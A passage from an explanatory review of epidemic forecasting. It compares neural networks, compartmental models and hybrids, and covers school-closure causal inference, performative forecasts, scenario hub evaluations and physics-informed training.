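| Hybrid, learned correction | 1,021% | 55% | 57% | 89% |
| Random forest | 2,011% | 57% | 67% | 71% |

The comparison was not fair to the other four models. The persistence forecast was made only one day ahead and started from the true value each day. Satwani and Mishra fitted the SEIR model once and then kept its transmission rate fixed for all 223 days. In India, it predicted almost no cases throughout, so its error was 100%.

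The random forest received new data during the test, but the latest case count it used was a week old. Its training data ended around December 2021 because Satwani and Mishra set aside the next seven months to estimate its forecast ranges, so it learned almost nothing from the Omicron wave.

The persistence forecast even used information from the future. Satwani and Mishra smoothed the counts with a seven-day average centred on each day, so the value for day 9 averages days 6 to 12 and the value for day 10 averages days 7 to 13. The two values share six of their seven days, so they are bound to be close. Using the value for day 9 as the forecast for day 10 also brings in the counts for days 10, 11 and 12, which no live forecaster would have.

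A fairer test would give every model the same recent data, refit each one regularly and compare them at the same horizon. This test still shows that an SEIR model can't predict new waves if nobody updates it, and that neither kind of machine-learning addition solves the problem. The learned correction reduced the SEIR model's root mean squared error by 1% to 13% in all four countries, but in India it made the percentage error ten times larger.

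### New diseases

In the first weeks of a new disease, a neural network has no past seasons to learn from. A mechanistic model can start from a few assumptions about how the disease spreads, although the eventual peak is hard to estimate from early counts. Few studies directly compare the two in this situation. Béchade and colleagues simulated a similar one, in which nearly everyone starts out susceptible, but did not include neural networks.

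In 2014, the US military's research agency, DARPA, invited teams to forecast how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that had recently reached the Americas, would spread over about six months. *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge* reports that simpler models seemed to outperform more complex ones among the 38 final entries, but describes this analysis as cursory.

Networks trained from scratch can also fail badly. On one Colombian dataset in *EpiCastBench*, a temporal convolutional network's error was more than 20 times that of a naive forecast. Chronos-2, which was pretrained on other series, and a random forest both beat the naive forecast.

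Several teams now use simulated outbreaks to make up for missing historical data. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, match the latest counts to similar stretches of simulated epidemics and base the forecast on what happened next in those simulations. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, trained deep networks to forecast COVID-19 cases in US states, using different mixtures of real and simulated data, with and without genetic information about the virus. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* describes networks trained on a single disease as brittle in a new outbreak, and pretrains its own on simulated compartmental dynamics.

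Health agencies in several countries already use a model of this kind, called Mantis, according to *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated dataset behind it. Mantis was trained entirely on simulations and was not fitted to a particular disease. A network like this can forecast from the first few counts, but it learns about transmission from mechanistic models. If people in the simulations never change their behaviour, the network's forecasts are unlikely to account for such changes in a real epidemic.

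### Conditions that favour each kind

| Condition | What the tests show |
|---|---|
| Many years of data from many places | A neural network matched or beat TSIR on measles, but it had data from neighbouring towns that TSIR lacked. |
| About ten years of monthly data | Simple statistical models did as well as neural networks or better on dengue. Neither dengue study included a strong mechanistic model. |
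| Horizon of one or two weeks | Autoregressive models ranked well in simulated outbreaks. Mechanistic models gained slightly at two weeks, but not consistently on real COVID-19 data. |
| Horizon of months or years | The network beat TSIR on measles up to two years ahead, in a test that favoured it. An SEIR model with a fixed transmission rate missed later COVID-19 waves. |
| Rapid growth | A vector autoregression did best in simulated outbreaks, when it had accurate and timely data. |
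| Turning point | No kind reliably predicted one. An SEIR model did best in simulations once a steep decline was under way. |
| New pathogen | Hardly any test compares neural and mechanistic models directly. Simpler models seemed to do better on chikungunya, and networks trained on simulations depend on the simulator's assumptions. |

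## Which policy questions can a forecast of case counts not answer?

An official can't use a forecast of case counts directly to decide whether to close schools, because she needs to know how many cases to expect with schools open and how many with schools closed. An ordinary forecast gives a single range that already includes a guess about what she will do. Officials have the same problem when they consider vaccinating an age group or lifting a restriction. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to open next week, however, can use a forecast of admissions directly, because opening beds doesn't change how many people fall ill.

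### What a network learns from past closures

Suppose a neural network trains on 20 weeks of data from one region. The disease spread fast in ten weeks and slowly in the other ten. Closing schools always reduced the growth factor (one week's cases divided by the previous week's) by 20%. Officials heard from doctors when the disease was spreading fast, and closed schools in nine of those ten weeks but in only one of the slow weeks.

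| Growth factor | Schools open | Schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast spread | 1.5 (1 week) | 1.2 (9 weeks) |
| Slow spread | 1.0 (9 weeks) | 0.8 (1 week) |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.16 |

If the network's only input is whether schools were open, it learns that cases grow by 5% a week when schools are open and 16% when they are closed. These predictions are good as long as officials keep closing schools for the same reason, because a closure is then a sign of fast spread. But if an official switches the input from "open" to "closed" to see what a closure would do, the predicted growth more than triples.

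Statisticians write the average growth *G* in weeks when schools happened to be closed as E[*G* | closed], and the average growth if somebody closed them regardless of circumstances as E[*G* | do(closed)]. To calculate the second, they compare fast weeks with fast weeks and slow weeks with slow weeks, then weight each kind of week *z* by how common it is:

$$E[G\mid do(\text{closed})]=\sum_z E[G\mid \text{closed},z]\,P(z)=0.5\times1.2+0.5\times0.8=1.0$$

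The same sum for open schools gives 1.25, so the calculation correctly estimates that closure reduces growth by 20%. It works only if the data include whatever prompted the closures. Recent case counts would include part of what officials knew, but probably not what they had heard from doctors. The calculation would also fail if officials had closed schools in every fast week, because there would be no fast week with open schools to compare.

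### A closure as a cut in β

A compartmental model can simulate a school closure without data on past closures. The modeller multiplies the transmission rate β by 1 − *c* from the day schools close, where *c* is the share of transmission that the closure prevents, and runs the model with and without the change. The table shows the results for the long infection from the earlier example (β = 0.3, R0 = 3), with schools closed from the first day to the last. The values of *c* are assumed rather than measured.

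| Assumed cut in β | Growth in infections over two weeks | Share infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 30% |
| 10% | 11-fold | 26% |
| 20% | 7-fold | 22% |
| 30% | 5-fold | 17% |

The case counts so far fit every row equally well, because the closure hasn't happened yet. The modeller has to get *c* from another source. The value of *c* depends on how much transmission takes place in schools, whether pupils meet elsewhere instead, and whether their parents stay at home with them.

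It is often unclear from past epidemics what each measure did, because governments tended to introduce several at once. *Infection History Shapes Co-Epidemic Dynamics*, a modelling study of COVID-19 and influenza, represents distancing, masks and fewer indoor gatherings as one combined cut in contacts because their individual effects are hard to separate. That is reasonable for a package of measures, but officials can't use it to work out what closing schools alone would do.

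Estimating the curve without a school closure also requires an assumption about how people would behave. If many parents would keep their children at home during a bad wave anyway, closing schools changes less than the table suggests. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a review of 276 studies that modelled COVID-19 interventions, only 38% of which tried to include behaviour, often through a single factor such as mobility. It also warns that different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same data about equally well while implying different reproduction numbers.

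Vaccination is usually easier to model because trials measure how well a vaccine protects people, but its effectiveness outside trials may differ. A review of measles models describes an SEIR model of 79 zones in Ethiopia that fitted the data better when vaccine effectiveness was well below the usual 93%. Assuming 93% there would probably have overstated the benefit of a vaccination campaign.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

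Publishing a forecast is a kind of intervention, because it can change the outcome being forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. An epidemic forecast can likewise change the course of the epidemic if it frightens people into staying at home.

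Suppose a region will have 1,200 admissions if nobody publishes a forecast, and people prevent one admission for every two in a published forecast. A forecast of 1,200 would then lead to 600 admissions. A forecast of 800 would be correct, because people would prevent 400 admissions and 800 would remain. But to arrive at 800, the forecaster would need to know how strongly people would react.

Sometimes no forecast can be right, because officials' response to it changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example in which officials impose distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge is above 50%. The surge always comes without distancing and never comes with it. A forecast of 90% therefore leads officials to prevent the surge, while a forecast of 10% leads them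 to do nothing, and the surge comes. Every other probability fails in the same way.

The solution is to make a separate forecast for each possible decision, in this case a surge without distancing and no surge with it. Both forecasts remain correct whatever officials decide, as long as they affect cases only through that decision. If the public also reads the forecasts and stays home, the forecaster has to account for that.

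Scoring is harder to fix, because the weighted interval score rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that when it does, ordinary scores can't in general be relied on to reward correct forecasts. This holds even when forecasters make a separate forecast for each possible decision, because only the forecast for the decision actually made is ever tested.

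Suppose the true risk of a surge is 50% without distancing and zero with it, and officials impose distancing only if the forecast risk without it is above 60%. If a forecaster honestly says 50%, officials do nothing, and her expected Brier score (the squared error of a probability, so lower is better) is 0.25. If she says 70%, officials impose distancing, no surge comes, and her forecast of zero risk under distancing gets a perfect score of zero. Nobody can catch the exaggeration, because nobody sees what would have happened without distancing. One remedy Boeken and colleagues describe is to tie part of the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out for the officials. The officials didn't think distancing was worthwhile at a 50% risk, so tricking them into it would reduce her reward.

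Good calibration doesn't rule out such problems. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts which influence events can match the outcome probabilities exactly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives every city a 50% chance of a surge, and people respond with just enough caution that half the cities have one. Her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding where to send staff.

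Short horizons reduce the problem, since a new policy takes time to affect hospital admissions. At longer horizons, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue that a pandemic model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic for the better. That seems right, but it is dangerous to judge a model this way afterwards, because the record can be the same whether the model prompted people to prevent a wave or was simply too pessimistic. Modellers therefore need separate evidence that people reacted to the forecast.

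### How scenario projections have held up

A scenario projection avoids part of this problem because its assumptions about policy are explicit. Those assumptions rarely hold exactly, so comparing the projection with what happened is not enough to check it.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* is the largest check of scenario projections so far. It covers 14 public rounds released between February 2021 and November 2022. Most rounds combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as how easily a variant spreads, with two about another uncertainty or an intervention. The real values fell between the two assumptions in 14 of the 19 cases that the researchers could check. New variants were the main difficulty and made the assumptions wrong in seven of the 14 rounds. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks.

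The researchers scored the hub's ensemble only in the scenarios and weeks that turned out closest to reality, which were 31% of the total. They compared it with a forecast of no change and with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts.

| | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| WIS relative to no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
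| WIS relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The projections were clearly better than assuming no change, even months ahead. They were worse than the four-week forecasts, unsurprisingly, since those used much more recent data. The ensemble's ranges were too narrow, although the typical individual model did far worse, with only about 40% of outcomes inside its 95% range. The ensemble identified only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing. It missed the size and timing of the Delta wave but projected the first Omicron wave very well, after early data from South Africa helped the hub choose its assumptions.

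*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) shows that scoring only the scenarios closest to what happened can be misleading. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospitalizations if half the population gets vaccinated. Only 40% do, and there are 1,000 hospitalizations, so the projection looks perfect. But if vaccinating half the population would have led to 800 hospitalizations, the model was 200 too high, and the lower vaccination rate hid the error.

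Howerton and Lessler tested ways around this on simulated epidemics in 50 places. Scoring only the closest scenario gave biased results. They got better estimates by rerunning each model with the actual vaccination rate and studying how its error changed with that rate. Using differences between places to estimate what would have happened at the assumed rates also worked better. The test was easier than real forecasting, though, because the data were perfect and the models had nearly the right structure.

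For a policy decision, the difference between two scenarios matters more than either projection alone. If a model overstates hospitalizations by 20% both with and without a vaccine, it still correctly estimates the percentage the vaccine prevents. The hub evaluation did not test these differences, and it lacked the data to check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would predict the effect of closing schools.

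Officials have still relied on such differences. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023) report in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* that the hub projected that vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 would prevent 7% to 9% of cases, hospitalizations and deaths across all ages between November 2021 and mid-March 2022, if no new variant appeared. The US vaccine advisory committee used this result when it recommended the vaccine for that age group. A network trained only on earlier American case counts could not have learned this effect, because the country had not yet vaccinated children that young.

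The hub added influenza in 2022, but there seems to be no comparable evaluation of its influenza projections. *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* describes four scenarios for 2022–23 that varied prior immunity and the impact of vaccination. When prior immunity was low, it looked plausible that the peak would be as high as in the larger pre-pandemic seasons. For 2023–24, *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) projected changes in combined hospitalizations ranging from a 31% fall to a 55% rise, depending on variants and vaccination. The projections captured the combined peak but missed COVID-19's several waves.

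In August 2025, CDC modelled two COVID-19 scenarios for the coming winter, with and without a new variant that could partly escape immunity. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the scenarios got the timing of the peak about right but overestimated its size. Hospital admissions peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 people, less than half of the previous winter's 4.2. CDC suggests several reasons, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder illness and less complete reporting. It also mentions the absence of a new variant, but one of the scenarios assumed that, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.

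A projected difference can also look more certain than it is. *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)*, a page from the European scenario hub RespiCompass, includes the hub's influenza projections for people aged 65 and over in 2024–25. The projected change in doctor's visits from the previous season ranged from −2% to 92%, but the effect of 10% more vaccination ranged only from 6% to 7%. The second range is narrow mostly because the models shared a set of assumptions and no scenario allowed for a vaccine that matched the virus poorly.

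### Can machine learning test interventions?

In *Bridging Traditional Modeling and Artificial Intelligence in Measles Epidemiology*, Baiasu, Rotaru-Zavaleanu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 studies, 31 on measles and the rest on related diseases. They conclude that no machine-learning tool they found can replicate mechanistic models' "capacity for transparent, parameter-driven intervention testing". They found no AI or hybrid model in routine national use for measles surveillance or vaccination policy.

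The review is narrative and doesn't formally score study quality, so it can't establish that such tools don't exist. It also describes hybrid models as generating counterfactual scenarios, which is somewhat at odds with its conclusion. Two kinds of machine learning provide a more direct test of the claim.

The first is causal machine learning, which uses learning algorithms to estimate the effect of an intervention. It makes the same correction as in the school example, but can adjust for dozens of conditions instead of one. It could therefore estimate the effect of past school closures without transmission equations, if the data included what prompted the closures and covered similar weeks when schools were open.

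Such an estimate applies to the conditions in which the closures took place. The next closure may have a different effect if more people are immune or if officials act earlier. Infections also spread between places, so closing schools in one town can reduce cases in the next, which makes the second town a poor comparison. In Howerton and Lessler's simulations, the statistical method that compared places overestimated infections at low vaccination rates where R0 was high. The method that relied on SIR models had this problem less consistently, because those models represent how immunity slows an epidemic. It would be sensible to estimate the cut in β from past closures and then use a compartmental model to calculate its effects.

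The second is the neural emulator, a network trained to imitate a mechanistic simulator with less computation. If a simulation takes an hour and officials want to compare 20 closure plans under 50 sets of parameters, the 1,000 runs would take about six weeks on one computer. A modeller could instead run a few hundred combinations, train a network to predict the simulator's output from its settings, and use it to estimate the rest almost immediately.

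*MEmilio* (2026), a paper on epidemic simulation software, describes graph networks of this kind that take the strictness of interventions as an input. These networks can compare interventions, so the measles review's claim is wrong if read broadly. But they inherit the simulator's assumptions, including how much interventions reduce β, as do the forecasting networks trained on simulated outbreaks. Gao, Li and An (2026) add in *DEpiABS* that emulators gain speed by giving up the ability to trace a result to its mechanism, which is the transparency Baiasu and colleagues had in mind.

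An emulator may also fail on plans unlike those in its training runs. *ABM-UDE* (2026) presents an emulator of an agent-based model but tests it on only one fixed schedule of interventions, so the results don't show whether it could rank different schedules. This gap is easier to fill than most in epidemic modelling because modellers can run the original simulator on any plan and measure the emulator's error, whereas they can't rerun a real epidemic under a different policy.

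## What is gained when a neural network sets the rates of a compartmental model?

To make a forecast, a compartmental model needs a transmission rate β for every future day, and many modellers keep it near its latest estimate. A neural network can instead learn how β has changed with people's movements, the season or the recent course of the epidemic. The compartmental equations then calculate infections from the network's rates. The clearest gains have come early in an outbreak, when there are too few counts to fit a compartmental model on its own. But the learned rates can be badly wrong even when the forecasts are good.

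### How the forecast error trains the network

The equations are those of the SIR model, except that the network now supplies β:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta_\theta(t)SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta_\theta(t)SI-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. In many hybrid models the network also sets γ and other rates.

Nobody observes β, so nobody can give the network correct values to learn from. It learns from the error in the forecast instead. Suppose 100 people are infectious, nearly everyone else is susceptible, γ is 0.1 and the network sets β to 0.3. In steps of one day, infections grow by 20% a day, to 120 and then 144. If the actual number on the second day is 169, the forecast is 25 too low. A β of 0.31 would have given 146.4, so each extra 0.01 adds about 2.4 infections. The training algorithm calculates this effect from the equations and multiplies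 it by the effect of each weight on β:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial \beta}\cdot\frac{\partial \beta}{\partial \theta}$$

where *L* is the error to be reduced. The rest of the training works as it does for any other neural network.

Long forecasts make this kind of training unstable. In the example, changing β by 0.01 changes the number of infections by less than 2% after two days but by 28% after 30. Developers therefore often keep each rate between fixed limits:

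$$\beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,\sigma(a)$$

The function σ maps the network's raw output *a* to a number between 0 and 1. With limits of 0.1 and 0.5, β stays between those values whatever the data.

### Universal differential equations

A model of this kind is a universal differential equation (UDE), a term from *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) for a differential equation in which a neural network or another flexible function supplies some or all of the terms. Leaving out the fixed parameters, the general form is

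$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f\big(x,\,t,\,\mathrm{NN}_\theta(x,t)\big)$$

where *x* is the state of the epidemic, such as *S*, *I* and *R*, and *f* contains the equations that the modeller already trusts.

A neural network can also add a term to a compartmental model instead of setting one of its rates. *Learning COVID-19 Regional Transmission Using Universal Differential Equations in a SIR model* (Rojas-Campos and Stelz, 2023) uses a network to add the infections that arrive from neighbouring regions. On a simulated outbreak, this model was more accurate than a single-region SIR model or a network alone, though it became less accurate towards the end. Replacing the network with a regression formula reduced accuracy only slightly.

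*Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) goes further by adding a learned term to each of the three SIR equations. This lets the model fit more complicated data, but it also allows impossible results. *Structure-Preserving Universal Differential Equations for Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce case counts while allowing negative infections, a population that grows without limit or an outbreak where nobody is infected. A network that sets only the transmission rate β can't cause any of these as long as β isn't negative. New infections are always β*SI*, so they stop when nobody is infectious, and everyone who leaves one compartment enters another.

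### Google Cloud's COVID-19 model

In 2020, Google Cloud built a hybrid model to forecast COVID-19 in American states and counties. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, by Arık, Li and colleagues, extended SEIR to ten compartments. These separated documented from undocumented infections and included patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators.

The learned part was much simpler than a deep network. Each rate was a weighted sum of inputs, squeezed between limits as above. The inputs for β included mobility, restrictions, population density and past counts. All states shared the same weights, so the model could apply what it learned in one state to another, and each state also had a small adjustment. Future values of inputs such as mobility are also unknown, so a separate set of boosted trees forecast the inputs that change over time.

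Arık and colleagues tested the learned rates and the extra compartments separately. The table gives the average error in 14-day forecasts of deaths by state, over three forecast dates in May and June 2020.

| | Without learned rates | With learned rates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SEIR compartments | 78 | 42 |
| Google's compartments | 45 | 28 |

Learned rates cut the error by 46% with the standard compartments and by 38% with Google's. Partial teacher forcing had a much larger effect, and without it the average error rose above 1,300 deaths. This training technique partly replaces the model's running estimates with reported counts, which keeps early errors from compounding.

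Those tests used revised data, but Arık and colleagues also compared the model with four others on seven dates, using only the counts available at the time. Google's model had an average error of 38.4 deaths. Three of the other models averaged between 44 and 93, but the fourth, YYG, averaged 37.8. YYG was an SEIR model with the usual compartments and rates that didn't change over time. It was tuned only to predict deaths, whereas Google's model had to predict every compartment at once. Still, an official who wanted a forecast of deaths would have done just as well with the simpler model.

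Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021) next tested the model in real time. In *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, they report on four-week forecasts published daily for the United States and Japan over eight weeks from November 2020. The error in national forecasts of new deaths was 7% for the United States and 29% for Japan. For total American deaths since the start of the pandemic, the model had a lower average error than 32 of the 33 COVID-19 Forecast Hub models it was compared with, significantly so for 13 of them. It had no significant advantage on cases, perhaps because case counts were less reliable.

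This is a strong live record, but the learned rates may have contributed little to it. Arık and colleagues found that replacing constant rates with learned ones improved forecasts by 1.6% ± 2.9% for deaths and 2.2% ± 3.7% for cases, so there may have been no benefit. Partial teacher forcing, by contrast, improved the forecasts of deaths by 34.9% ± 9.4%.

### Learning from earlier outbreaks

HG-DCM (History-Guided Deep Compartmental Model) is designed for the first weeks of a new outbreak. Its compartmental part is DELPHI, an extended SEIR model with 11 states and 12 parameters, some of which describe when and how fast society reacts. Fitting DELPHI alone to two weeks of daily counts means estimating 12 parameters from 14 numbers, so many sets of parameters will fit, and some produce forecasts of enormous epidemics.

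HG-DCM sets the parameters with a convolutional network instead. The network takes in the first two to eight weeks of cases and facts about the disease and the country, such as how the disease spreads and how much the country spends on health. It outputs one set of 12 parameters for the whole outbreak, unlike Google's model, whose rates can change daily. DELPHI then uses these parameters to calculate the cases up to week 12.

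The developers trained the network on past outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola, SARS, dengue and influenza. The training error for a past outbreak includes the weeks after the input ends, so the network can learn how outbreaks with similar beginnings turned out. The error for the current outbreak includes only the weeks observed so far.

The developers tested HG-DCM on the start of COVID-19 in 227 locations. With two weeks of data, its median error was 59% lower than that of DELPHI fitted separately to each location. The reduction was 50% with four weeks and 22% with six, and with eight weeks the difference was no longer statistically significant. HG-DCM also beat a recurrent network trained on the same past outbreaks, by 84%, 73% and 53% with four, six and eight weeks of data. The hybrid therefore did better than a compartmental model fitted without past outbreaks and, in most of the tests,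 better than a neural network without compartmental equations.

It is less clear how much of this came from data on past outbreaks. A version without that data did worse, but it also lacked the facts about diseases and countries. Some forecasts may also have benefited from information about the future, unless the developers cut off the training data by calendar date. Each location's data start when it passes 100 cases, so the first eight weeks in a country that COVID-19 reached late overlap with the forecast period in a country it reached early.

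A test on mpox in 2022 used only outbreaks from before that year as historical data. HG-DCM had the lowest average error with two, four and six weeks of mpox data, which supports the main result. But neither test included a simple statistical forecast, and DELPHI is a weak baseline when it has to estimate many parameters from so little data.

### When transmission keeps changing

Learning rates becomes harder when a disease returns in waves. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, tried several ways of combining networks with equations and catalogued how they failed. Some of their tests used an SIRS model, in which recovered people lose their immunity at a rate δ and become susceptible again:

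$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI+\delta R,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I-\delta R$$

| Design | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Network learns all the changes itself, without epidemic equations | Fitting the first 20% of a simulated SIR epidemic | Forecasting the other 80%, even with *S*, *I* and *R* all observed |
| Similar network, trained to run backwards as well as forwards | No accurate forecasts | Simulated SIR epidemics, with all three observed or only *I* |
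| Physics-informed network, penalized for breaking the equations | Simulated SIR epidemics, and SIRS ones with all three observed | Simulated SIRS epidemics with only *I* observed |
| Network sets the rates of an SIRS model | Simulated SIRS epidemics with only *I* observed | Several waves of real influenza-like illness |

The first network failed even though Su and colleagues required its *S*, *I* and *R* to be non-negative and add up to 1. Those constraints prevent impossible numbers, but they don't make the predicted epidemic slow as susceptible people run out. Running the network backwards didn't help either, because it added no information about uncounted people.

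The most important failure when a neural network sets the rates of a compartmental model is that it can fit past waves with the wrong mixture of causes and then predict the next one badly. A new wave can come from a higher transmission rate (β) in winter or from people losing their immunity, and the number of infections alone isn't enough to tell which.

Su and colleagues' remedy, EpiNode, gives the network separate signals for slow and fast changes. It first splits the infection series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder by separating slow oscillations from fast ones. To project them forward, it continues the trend in a straight line, repeats the last cycle of the seasonal pattern and holds the remainder at its past average.

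Suppose 4% of doctor visits this week are for influenza-like illness, made up of a trend of 2.5 points, a seasonal effect of 1.2 and a remainder of 0.3. The trend is rising by 0.01 points a week, so EpiNode uses a trend of 2.6 for ten weeks from now. If the cycle lasts 52 weeks, it takes the seasonal effect from 42 weeks ago, say −0.8, and it sets the remainder to about zero. Each of these three components, along with some of its earlier values, goes into its own small network. Another network combines the results and sets the rates β, γ and δ, and the SIRS equations produce the forecast.

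EpiNode had the lowest average error on all five datasets, four simulated and one real. Its root mean squared error was 21% to 63% below that of the best competing model. The real dataset covered three years of weekly data on influenza-like illness in one US region. EpiNode trained on about the first 110 weeks and forecast the remaining 47, which included the winter of 2024–25. On average, it predicted the right week for the peak but underestimated its height, while five of the other models got the timing wrong by 28 weeks.

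Much of that success may come from the seasonal signal rather than the epidemic equations. Repeating the last cycle gives a rough date for the next peak. The natural baseline would be a forecast that adds the extended trend and season together, but Su and colleagues didn't include one. They also tuned EpiNode's decomposition separately for each dataset, while the competing models ran with default settings. In two other regions, where the size of the peaks changed more abruptly, EpiNode underestimated the surge.

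EpiNode also gives no range around its forecasts, so a hospital manager couldn't tell how much higher than the forecast the peak might be.

### Can the learned rates be read as real?

Ordinary compartmental models already have an identifiability problem, and letting β change every day makes it worse.

*Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data* (Pollicott, Wang and Weiss, 2009) proves that an SIR model can reproduce almost any smooth infection curve exactly if its transmission rate, β, can change over time. The only condition is that infections never fall as fast as they would if transmission stopped. A perfect fit is therefore almost no evidence that the model is right. Even when the recovery rate, γ, is known, infinitely many versions of β fit the same curve, each with a different starting value.

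All three rows below give the same growth rate, β*S* − γ, of about 0.05 a day.

| Recovery rate γ | Share susceptible | β | Rt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.28 | 1.25 |

If studies of patients have established γ, Rt is much more reliable than β, because Rt depends only on the growth rate and γ. To estimate β, a modeller also needs to know how many people are susceptible, for example from an immunity survey.

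EpiNode starts by assuming nobody is immune, which can't be right for influenza-like illness in July 2022. If half the population was immune, the learned transmission rate β would tend to start at about half its true value, but the forecast for the next few weeks could still be good.

Su and colleagues tested EpiNode on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true rates, and counted how often each learned rate moved in the same direction as the true one. EpiNode was right 67% of the time for transmission (β), 51% for recovery (γ) and 41% for loss of immunity (δ), compared with about 50% for guessing. It therefore learned something about changes in transmission but nothing useful about changes in recovery or loss of immunity. Su and colleagues also report that the learned rates stayed within the true ranges, but EpiNode's limits on each rate largely guarantee that.

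Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, found an even larger gap between how well a hybrid fit the data and how accurately it estimated the rates. In a simulated SIR epidemic where β changed over time, a conventional hybrid with 34 parameters matched infections to within 1.1%, but its β was off by 20%. Their own hybrid had eight parameters, chosen partly by how well the data could determine them, and its error in β was 0.16%. The smaller size can't explain all of the improvement, since the conventional method estimated β less accurately even with a network of that size.

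The precision of the parameter estimates also depended on the kind of data. With 60 measurements from one outbreak, the widest confidence interval for any of the small model's parameters was 1,757% of the estimate. Extending the record of that outbreak to 80 measurements reduced the figure to 474%. Using 40 measurements from each of two outbreaks that began with different numbers of susceptible and infectious people reduced it to 17%. Health agencies can't arrange a second outbreak, but data from several regions might serve the same purpose if β changed in the same way in all of them.

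More data of the same kind may not be enough to identify the true β. Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* that, under certain conditions, training gets closer to the best possible fit as the network grows, the data increase and the calculation becomes more precise. But if several versions of β fit equally well, training may not settle on the true one.

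R0 can be harder to learn than β during an outbreak. It describes a population in which nobody is infected yet, so if the network's rates depend on the current state of the epidemic, R0 depends on the rates the network outputs for that uninfected state. *Structure-Preserving Universal Differential Equations for Epidemic Dynamics* points out that outbreak data may not include this state. A network trained in the middle of a wave could then give a precise R0 that is an extrapolation.

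The true parameter values in a real outbreak are unknown, but two models' estimates can be compared. With four weeks of COVID-19 data, HG-DCM and DELPHI produced significantly different estimates for seven of their 12 shared parameters, including the infection rate. HG-DCM's estimates varied less from place to place, which its developers present as a strength. This consistency probably makes the forecasts more stable, but a network that has learned typical values from past outbreaks would give similar estimates everywhere even if the places really differed.

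The weights in Google's model are also easy to misread. In the American version from the live test, school closures ranked first among the changing inputs that set the contact rate for undocumented infections, and Arık and colleagues suggest that closures may have reduced the spread more than other measures did. In the Japanese version, the standard error of a symptom survey ranked second. A survey's standard error can't affect transmission, so it must have ranked highly because it was correlated with something that does. School closures may have ranked first for the same reason, since governments often closed schools when they introduced other restrictions.

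## What is gained when epidemic equations are built into a network's training?

When a network sets the rates of a compartmental model, the equations calculate the infections, so the forecast always satisfies them. A developer can instead let the network predict infections itself and use the equations only in training. Training penalizes a physics-informed neural network whenever its output violates the equations. Other networks learn from outbreaks simulated by a mechanistic model. Both approaches help most when real data are scarce. But physics-informed networks have so far forecast about as well as compartmental models fitted in the usual way, and they fail badly when the equations leave out something important, such as a lockdown.

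### The physics-informed loss

The simplest physics-informed network takes the date *t* as its input and gives estimates of *S*, *I* and *R* for that date. The network is a smooth formula, so the training software can calculate exactly how fast each output changes over time. It then compares that speed with the one the SIR equations require. The difference is the residual, which for infections is

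$$r_I(t)=\frac{d\hat I}{dt}-\left(\beta\hat S\hat I-\gamma\hat I\right)$$

where the hats mark the network's estimates. Suppose β is 0.3, γ is 0.1, and the network estimates that 90% of people are susceptible and 1% infectious. The equations then require the infectious share to rise by 0.17 percentage points a day. If the network's curve rises by 0.25 points, the residual is 0.08 points.

Training minimizes the error on the data plus a weight *w* times the violation of the equations:

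$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat I(t_i)-I_i\big)^2+\frac{w}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(r_S(t_j)^2+r_I(t_j)^2+r_R(t_j)^2\big)$$

The first sum covers the *N* dates with data. The second covers *M* dates that the developer chooses, which need no data. Training can adjust β and γ along with the network's weights.

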